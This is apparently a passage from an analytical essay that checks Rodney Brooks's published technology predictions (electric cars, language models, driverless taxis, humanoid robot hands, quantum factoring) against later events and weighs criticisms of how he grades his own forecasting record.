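Brooks may have changed some of the accurate NET dates to light blue, which would make their number slightly lower. The single NIML is the Hyperloop, a scheme for sending passengers through tubes at high speed. He graded it after the last company working on it closed.

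Brooks did much better with "no earlier than" (NET) predictions, which come true if nothing happens, than with deadlines, of which he missed three out of nine. Some of the deadlines he met were also easy. Three were about academics and journalists starting to discuss the limits of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers). One had a deadline of 2017, which had already passed when he published the prediction. The one prediction he admits was too pessimistic was about how soon venture capitalists would see through the hype about deep learning. He blamed the error on his frustration with them.

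Some green grades also depend on definitions Brooks added later. In 2018 he predicted that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any US home, including its clutter and steps. In January 2026 he reported that none had, but he excluded small four-legged robots, which he considers unsafe around children and useless for anything except scrambling about. That exclusion is reasonable for a household robot, but the 2018 prediction did not include it.

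### Four predictions in detail

One of Brooks's clearest successes was his prediction that battery-electric cars, excluding hybrids, would make up 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. For a while this looked too pessimistic. In the third quarter of 2022 the share was 6%, and sales had risen by 68% in a year. In January 2023 Brooks calculated that if this growth continued, the share in 2025 would be 28% (6% × 1.68³).

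The growth did not continue. The share reached a record 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025, when buyers hurried to claim a federal tax credit before it ended, but was under 8.5% for the whole year. In July 2026, six months early, Brooks graded the date accurate and called it "probably wildly optimistic". He deserves more credit for this result than for most, because anyone can check the sales figures and people told him in 2018 that he was obviously wrong.

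Brooks grades his prediction about the "next big thing" in AI more generously. He predicted that a generally agreed successor "beyond deep learning" would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers about it. In January 2024 he decided that large language models were the successor. The timing fits, since ChatGPT became widely known in 2023 and the main paper behind such models, "Attention Is All You Need", appeared in June 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) asks himself whether he had seen language models coming and answers "No and yes". He had expected something big at about that time, but had no idea what it would be.

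Language models are deep neural networks, so it is hard to count them as something beyond deep learning. Brooks had applied this test himself in January 2022, when he wrote that the leading candidates all came out of deep learning and that there was still no completely new big thing. He got the timing right but misjudged the technology. A year later he wrote that the successor might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, and predicted that language models "may find a niche" but would be very difficult to build real systems with. In 2021 he had written that the output of GPT-3, an early large language model, would keep it out of any serious product.

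Brooks judged his prediction about conversation more strictly. In 2018 he predicted a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and does not easily fall into repeated patterns, with a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. By January 2024 he considered half of this done. People could talk aloud to ChatGPT, and it did not repeat itself in obvious ways, but it remembered only the text of the current exchange. In January 2026 he wrote that he had been too optimistic, because such an agent would need to remember past events and would probably need its model updated continuously. Another judge might have been more generous, since by 2025 OpenAI had given ChatGPT a memory that carried over between conversations. This still falls well short of the agent Brooks describes, which would understand what had changed in a person's world since yesterday.

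The missed deadline in spaceflight was for tourist trips to the edge of space. Brooks predicted that flights would start running more than once a week no earlier than 2022 and by 2026. Of the two companies in the business, Virgin Galactic last flew in June 2024 and then stopped to build new vehicles. Blue Origin flew seven times in 2025, against the 52 or more that the prediction required, and said it was aiming for weekly flights. In January 2026 Brooks thought 2028 was starting to look plausible for weekly flights. At the end of that month, Blue Origin paused its tourist flights for two years to concentrate on getting people to the Moon.

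Brooks graded the deadline too optimistic. He did not use the company's change of plan as an excuse, just as he had refused in 2021 to let other forecasters blame Covid for their missed dates. He argued then that unexpected events are what delay new technology.

### The driverless taxi

The most disputable grade is for a prediction about driverless taxis. Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with "arbitrary pick and drop off locations" before 2032, even in a restricted area. By the end of 2024 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was carrying passengers around San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. In January 2025 Brooks acknowledged that this looked and felt like the service he had described, eight years early. He did not name a grade in that comment, but it fits "hemming and hawing", and in July 2026 he used Waymo as his first example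 of that grade. He no longer counts the prediction as open.

Brooks has two objections to calling Waymo's service driverless in his sense. The cars choose where to stop, and in about two dozen rides in 2025 they rarely dropped him right at his house. They also rely on three groups of people. Customer agents answer calls from passengers. When a car is stuck, remote staff look at its camera images and send it commands, for example to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. They advise the car but do not steer it. Gig workers earn around $20 a job, through an app called Honk, to go out and fix small problems such as a door that a passenger left open. Waymo does not advertise how often its remote staff step in, but Brooks repeats an estimate of once every few miles.

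A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 gave some support to his second objection. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that this was safe. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day and sent so many requests that the replies came late, and stationary cars blocked busy junctions. Waymo paused the service, then changed its software to make the cars act more decisively in a power cut.

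Brooks gave his strict definition of driverless in January 2019, years before Waymo opened its San Francisco service to the public, so he did not invent it to rescue the prediction. He wrote that the term meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". Whether Waymo fails this test is arguable, because its remote staff give advice and do not drive.

Brooks has also applied the definition unevenly. In July 2026, when he graded the prediction about 50 cities, he decided to count services with remote helpers. Doing so didn't threaten his prediction. Waymo operated in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have had to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. San Francisco had a driverless taxi service in the ordinary sense of the words by 2024, so Brooks was too pessimistic by about eight years.

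### Five predictions for 2036

With so few of the old dates left, Brooks made five directional predictions in 2025 about what will or will not happen by 1 January 2036. As Brooks sets out in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, they are:

- *Quantum computers.* The successful ones will imitate physical systems directly instead of running general computations, and will matter mainly for materials and physics.
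- *Self-driving cars.* In the US, success or failure depends entirely on Waymo and on Zoox, which Amazon owns. How often people have to intervene will determine whether the services are profitable.
- *Humanoid robots.* "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." Walking humanoids will stay too dangerous for people to be close to, unless engineers develop new types of mechanical system.
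- *Neural computation.* Academics will produce several promising alternatives to the simple artificial neurons that date from 1960, but no clear winner.
- *Large language models.* Models that can explain which data led to which outputs will be key to good deployments, and developers will compete to build mechanisms that keep the models under control.

These predictions will be harder to grade than most of those on the 2018 list. Brooks sets no threshold for "pathetic", and he allows that dexterity may improve markedly over the decade and still be pathetic.

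### Robot hands

Brooks gave his reasons for the humanoid prediction in a September 2025 essay, "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity". In his summary of it, he says that companies training robots to use their hands are collecting the wrong data, that they are trying to learn the wrong thing, and that learning may not be the right approach at all. He is confident of the first two claims for at least the next ten years but concedes that the third may be wrong.

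Brooks's complaint is close to the one he made in 1991 about robots and bodies. Much of the humanoid robots' training relies on visual observation, and he thinks it ignores force and inertia, as if the robot were a character in a video game. People can pick up an object they cannot see, or handle several small things in one hand. He had seen no humanoid company show a robot doing either. Most of the grasps in their videos were slow pinches.

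A separate argument concerns safety. A walking humanoid that starts to lose its balance recovers by quickly putting a lot of energy into its movements, and it can injure someone if that fails. An ordinary emergency stop does not solve this, because a balancing robot may fall over when the power goes off. A lighter robot is less dangerous, but it can't support an elderly person getting out of bed, which is one of the main jobs its makers have in mind.

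Brooks has long worked on humanoid robots, and Rethink Robotics, his second company, delivered thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies. But his list of what humanoids cannot do was too sweeping. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, replied that his company's robot Digit can get up after a fall, recharge itself, and has moved more than 140,000 storage boxes for a paying commercial customer. Brooks published the reply in full. Hurst did agree with both points in the prediction. He does not expect humanlike dexterity soon, and Agility's safety plan is for Digit to stop and sit down before anyone can touch it.

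Two newer results, both published in November 2026, bear on the prediction. In "Gemini Robotics 2.5", Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The robot did useful work in a real factory, which is more than Brooks gave most humanoid companies credit for. But this was a proof of concept for one kind of job, so it does not show that the robot could handle the range of objects that a person can, or work safely beside people.

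The 96% success rate is also below what Brooks thinks customers need. In January 2025 he wrote that robots must succeed at least 99.9% of the time, and that getting there takes ten or more years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration. A robot with a 96% success rate fails 40 times in every 1,000 attempts, compared with once at 99.9%.

The other result is about control. In "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?", the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is impressive for a model not built specifically for robots, and it suggests that deciding what a body should do next may be less of an obstacle than Brooks expects. But a simulation is a poor test of his argument about hands, which depends on friction, force and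 slipping, the hardest things to simulate.

Neither result settles whether robots can cope with unfamiliar tasks. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an October report in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that robots trained on human demonstrations can perform complex tasks they have seen before but are highly likely to fail at others. Researchers disagree about whether more data will fix this, and Hurst calls the idea fundamentally flawed. In one hint of progress, a newer model from Physical Intelligence, π0.7, nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without training on that task.

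So far the evidence favours Brooks's ten-year prediction about robot hands, but its first year is not quite over, and humanoids are already doing factory work without humanlike dexterity. Brooks also expects robots to succeed without it, using wheels, grippers or suction cups, and he thinks people will still call them humanoids. In August 2026 he published *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an essay on how slowly inventions spread. His next scorecard is due on 1 January 2027.

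## What the scorecard shows about forecasting skill, and who has followed it

In 2018 Brooks complained that pundits could make wild predictions about AI with "no responsibility for being right or wrong". So he published his own predictions with fixed wording and dates, and returned to them every January, including the ones he got wrong. The 2018 post is still online, so anyone can compare it with the later grades. The date for the first driverless taxi service has been changed, however, so Brooks was wrong to write in January 2026 that he had never altered the original text.

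### Checking a claim about quantum computers

Readers also check his commentary. In the 2026 scorecard, Brooks wrote that digital quantum computers had factored numbers of up to 35 bits, or about 34 billion. Factoring means finding the smaller whole numbers that multiply to give a number, and much of the internet's security depends on this being hard for very large numbers. In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a thread that calvinfo started on the programmers' forum Hacker News, the user Strilanc objected that Brooks had misread his source and that the record was the number 35, not a 35-bit number.

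Strilanc was right. *The State of Factoring on Quantum Computers* (Willsch, Hanussek and colleagues, 2024) reports that digital quantum computers running Shor's algorithm, the best-known quantum method for factoring, had factored no number larger than 35, which is six bits long. The paper also reports a 39-bit result, which Brooks correctly described as a simulation on a conventional supercomputer. A footnote adds that even for 15, 21 and 35, researchers might not have found the simplified circuits they used without already knowing the factors.

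The correction helps Brooks's argument that quantum computers are progressing slowly. He had counted 31 doublings since IBM factored 15, a four-bit number, in 2001, and guessed that reaching the 1,024-bit numbers used in encryption could take another 500 years at that rate. Going from four bits to six in 23 years is far slower, and at that pace the remaining 1,018 bits would take more than 11,000 years. Neither figure is a serious forecast, because, as Strilanc also pointed out, the largest number factored is a poor measure of progress until error correction works. Brooks had still not corrected the post in April 2026.

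### Who decides what counts

Brooks grades his own predictions. In another Hacker News thread, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), several readers wanted an outside body to do it. One suggested Metaculus, a website that collects people's probabilities for future events and settles each question by rules written beforehand.

Brooks grades himself, but readers can check his grades because he prints each prediction with its date and his reasons. He has also marked himself down where a more lenient judge might not have. His record is much less subjective than most claims to have been right about AI. In a comment on Jotto999's post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), Zack M. Davis argued that looking back at an old debate and deciding whose view made later events less surprising is too subjective to count as a track record. Brooks mostly avoids this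 problem because he wrote down specific events in advance. The exception is his "hemming and hawing" grade, which he added seven years into the exercise and which requires him to decide after the event whether a product is what companies had promised.

Most of the complaints are about definitions. In calvinfo's thread, a reader called bhelkey accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" for excluding small four-legged robots, partly for child safety, from his prediction about cluttered homes. Another reader, LeifCarrotson, replied that those robots don't navigate around clutter but charge through it, like a radio-controlled car with its trigger taped down. bhelkey answered that this would have been a fair reason, but it wasn't the one Brooks gave. bhelkey has the better case, especially because the prediction was about a laboratory demonstration, which doesn't need to be safe for children.

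The argument over driverless taxis is more evenly balanced. bhelkey cited Waymo's reports to California, which showed about one "disengagement" per 10,000 miles in 2024. A reader called strange_quark, who said they had worked with such systems, replied that a disengagement means the car returns fully to manual control, so remote advice doesn't count, and that companies keep the frequency of that advice secret. bhelkey then agreed that a car needing help every 10 to 20 minutes would not be self-driving in the sense Brooks used. Waymo's spokesman told Michael Hiltzik, a Los Angeles Times columnist, that remote staff choose among paths when the car requests help, but that the car always remains in control and "a human cannot tele-operate" it.

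Brooks's defenders say the companies changed the meaning first. In 2017 the companies were promising cars that would need no human help, and people now use the same words for a taxi with a support centre. That is a fair complaint about the companies, but it doesn't establish which meaning to use for the grade. Brooks himself used the looser meaning in July 2026 for his prediction about 50 cities, where either meaning gave the same result.

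In his 2018 post, Brooks wrote that his milestones for driverless cars were "not about demonstrations, but about viable sustainable businesses", and that the true test was whether the owners were making money. Waymo does not publish its profits, so by that test the taxi prediction may still be open. This is a better defence than the one Brooks usually gives, but he put the condition in the introduction rather than beside the prediction, and his comments on Waymo's grade are about remote helpers and drop-off points.

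In the 2025 thread, a reader called sashank_1509 repeated the objection that language models are not a "next big thing" beyond deep learning. An exchange from 2018 also helps Brooks against this objection. When a commenter named Yann wrote that deep learning was not going away, Brooks agreed, but said he expected its hype bubble to burst and a "new poster child" for AI to replace it. ChatGPT fits the description of a new poster child well, but the bubble did not burst, and excitement about deep learning grew.

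These disputes are much easier to settle when Brooks defined his terms in advance. In 2018 he wrote that a flying car must be able to go anywhere an ordinary car can, and that a person without a pilot's licence must be able to travel 100 miles in it, mostly by air, after a few hours of training. One reader claimed in 2026 that a vehicle from Alef, which had just started manufacturing, already satisfied the prediction. Another pointed out that Alef planned to certify it as a low-speed vehicle, limited to about 25 miles an hour on public roads. That would keep it off motorways, so it wouldn't be able to go everywhere an ordinary car can, as Brooks's definition requires.

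### Betting against hype

Gwern, a writer on AI, suggested in the 2025 thread that a rock with "nothing in AI ever works" written on it could replace Brooks's yearly reviews. A reader called rexreed made a similar point about the "no earlier than" label, noting that a prediction of flying cars no earlier than 2025 would still be correct if they arrived in 2060.

A reader called Denzel replied that Brooks was answering executives who had promised these things within a few years. Brooks keeps a list of 20 such promises about self-driving cars, as they stood in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none came true. Saying "not yet" in 2018 therefore meant contradicting people with much more money and influence. But the list also supports gwern's point, because anyone who had bet against every promise would have been right about all 18.

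The 34 dates that Brooks has graded allow a rough comparison with gwern's rock, treated here as a rule of always forecasting that an event will not happen by the date given. On the "no earlier than" dates, this rule gives the same forecasts as Brooks and gets the same grades. On the nine deadlines, the rule is right three times and Brooks six. However, three of his six were easy forecasts about people starting to discuss the limits of deep learning. Without those, Brooks and the rule both get three out of six.

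So the totals are weak evidence of skill. Some of the predictions with both an earliest and a latest date are better evidence, because someone who always predicted that nothing would happen could not get them right. Brooks predicted that an American rocket would next carry people into orbit between 2019 and 2021, when the official schedule was still 2018. SpaceX did it in May 2020. The scorecard would be much more convincing with a few more predictions like this.

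### Forecasts without probabilities

Brooks also doesn't say how sure he is of each prediction. Forecasters often grade stated probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better.

Suppose two people make the same ten "not before" forecasts, and nine turn out right. The first person gave every forecast a 95% probability. Each correct forecast adds (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025 and the wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025, so the average is (9 × 0.0025 + 0.9025) / 10 = 0.0925. The second person gave every forecast a 60% probability. Each correct forecast adds 0.16 and the wrong one adds 0.36, for an average of 0.18. Lower is better, so the first person did about twice as well, because the higher confidence was justified. If only six of the ten had been right, the second person would have done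 better, with an average of 0.24 against 0.3625.

On Brooks's scorecard, both forecasters would have the same nine green marks and one red one, because the colors don't show how confident a forecaster was. Brooks's own confidence varied. He wrote "BY 2040 (I hope!)" for robot hands with good dexterity, but stated flatly that there would be no commercially viable Hyperloop before 2050.

A window of dates conveys some uncertainty, and a color is easier to understand than a squared error. In calvinfo's thread, a reader called sinuhe69 said that the most useful part was seeing how Brooks adjusted his views, not whether each answer was right, but still thought that every serious forecaster should give percentages. Brooks could easily have added them in 2018. They would have addressed much of the criticism about easy predictions, since a forecaster gets very little credit for being right about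 something nearly certain.

### The theory behind the dates

Brooks does have a general reason for expecting delay. In August 2026, Brooks described four time scales that he thinks people confuse:

- *Research.* A new idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
- *Hype.* An idea can go from obscurity to the business press very quickly. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, and about a year later they were on nearly every bus that advertised AI.
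- *Deployment at scale.* Software typically takes 20 years or more to go from a well-engineered product to mass adoption, and hardware takes longer.
- *Economic change.* A technology reshapes the economy only after more than 50 years of deployment at scale.

Brooks thinks people go wrong when they see the pace of progress in one area and expect the same pace in another. A laboratory may produce striking improvements every six months, while the companies that might use them take decades to reorganise.

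Brooks held this theory before he saw the results. In 2018 he was already sorting technologies by whether anyone had shown them in a laboratory, built prototypes or deployed them widely. He thought electric cars were fairly easy because they are mostly ordinary cars, and the Hyperloop very hard because nobody had built any of it. He also admitted that IPv6, a new internet addressing system that engineers defined in 1996, had fooled him. By his own rules of thumb, everyone should have been using it by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 it carried between 2% and 20% of traffic, depending on the type.

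Brooks's 2018 dates were often earlier than the theory implies. He allowed at least three years for a robot that carries parcels into houses to go from the laboratory to deployment, and only two for the conversational agent. Both gaps are far shorter than 20 years, which fits his own verdict that he was a little too optimistic overall.

Chatbots are the hardest case for the theory. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by late 2026 more than a billion people were using AI, so mass adoption took four years rather than twenty. Even counting from the 2017 paper behind language models, it took nine. When a commenter on the August essay suggested that generative AI might be shortening the cycle to about ten years, Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made in all his examples.

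The reply is a reasonable warning about a common bias, but it doesn't answer the evidence. Brooks would do better to separate people who use a chatbot from companies that rebuild their work around one. He makes part of this argument when he says that many businesses wait to see how others get on or don't want to change their practices. Robots and taxi fleets also could not spread the way chatbots do, because copying software costs almost nothing and chatbots run on phones people already own. His third time scale looks wrong for personal use of chatbots but may still be right for business. The claim about the economy will take decades to test.

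### What the 2018 list left out

Brooks chose which questions to answer, and he missed some of the biggest changes. His 2018 list has no item on AI in mathematics or programming. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). He found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). None of Brooks's dated predictions covers such a result, so it can't count for or against his scorecard.

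General-purpose models like Claude make some of Brooks's undated remarks look worse. In 2018 he wrote that AI would consist of "point solutions" for a very long time, but Claude both writes software and answers everyday questions. He also wrote that AI was less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence, though he admitted that he had made up the percentage. By January 2026 he acknowledged real progress in coding assistants, but he called programming a narrow field.

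Brooks also acknowledges that he did not foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket. It had launched 46 times when he wrote the list and 582 times eight years later, growth he calls very surprising. He had made no prediction about the number of launches, so this did not affect his score. He also nearly predicted that the price of Bitcoin would fall to $200, but decided that he knew too little about it. Leaving that prediction out was sensible, but it means that his results measure his skill on questions he picked rather than his understanding of technology in general.

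### Other scorekeepers

Others graded their own predictions in public before Brooks did. In January 2015 the technology columnist Robert Cringely reviewed his ten predictions for 2014, counted seven hits and said he was the only pundit who did this. Readers named two other writers who reviewed their own forecasts, and one reader cut Cringely's score to three. Cringely had counted a prediction about cloud computing as a hit while calling it "correct, but not yet". A reader objected that this standard would give him credit for things that had not happened.

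By then, the blogger Scott Alexander had put a percentage on each of his predictions for 2014. At the end of that year he tested whether his confidence matched the results, which Brooks's colors don't measure, by seeing whether, for example, about 80% of the predictions he had given an 80% chance came true.

Metaculus also doesn't let forecasters grade their own predictions. It hosts a yearly contest connected with Alexander's later blog, Astral Codex Ten (ACX). A reader in calvinfo's thread recommended the 2026 contest to anyone who wanted to see how hard it is to predict well without bending the rules. Entrants answer the same questions, so their scores show who did better, whereas Brooks's scorecard doesn't compare him with other forecasters.

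Forecasters on Metaculus can also change their minds. In the discussion under Jotto999's post, one forecaster described a question about when a single AI system would be able to handle both language tasks and games. He had expected it in 2034, while the site's users as a group expected it in 2042. When Google DeepMind published Gato, a model that did both, he moved his date to 2026. Brooks comments on new evidence every January, but his grade always depends on what he thought in 2018. His record is therefore a good test of long-range judgment, but it doesn't measure how well he learns from events. It also covers an unusually long period, so it can show whether his view of the next three decades was sound, which a yearly contest cannot.

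### Praise and imitation

Press coverage has been warm and not very critical. In *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, Hiltzik (2024) wrote that the predictions had "held up very well" and repeated without comment the claim that language models were the big thing beyond deep learning. He had written about the scorecard a year earlier, and in 2026 he wrote that people should be thankful for Brooks. He asked Waymo for its side in that column, but he mostly repeated Brooks's grades. Anonymous readers on Hacker News examined the grades much more critically.

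Bloggers have been just as friendly. *Worth Reading* (2021), a post on a computer networking blog, called Brooks the only predictor its writer knew of who wasn't afraid to check his forecasts against what happened. A forum post, *Rodney Brooks Prediction Scorecard for 2023* (2023), explained his system of labels, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who blogs about innovation, summarised the 2025 edition. Interest on Hacker News has varied, with 50 comments on the original list in 2018, four on the first scorecard, 185 on the one for 2025 and about 40 on the one for 2026.

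Of those who praised the scorecard, the blogger at Tao of Mac (2025) came closest to imitating it. He wrote that it made him feel less "out on a limb" with his own predictions, but he did not adopt Brooks's dates or grades.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, is a more likely candidate because he grades his AI predictions every year. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he judged his seven main predictions for 2024 "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for a new OpenAI model. A year later, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. Like Brooks, he is a sceptic who gives himself high marks, but he forecasts one year at a time and separates his predictions by confidence. Self-grading was also an established habit among columnists and bloggers before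 either of them took it up. The scorecard has clearly won Brooks attention and praise, but there is no good evidence that Marcus or any other forecaster took the practice from him.
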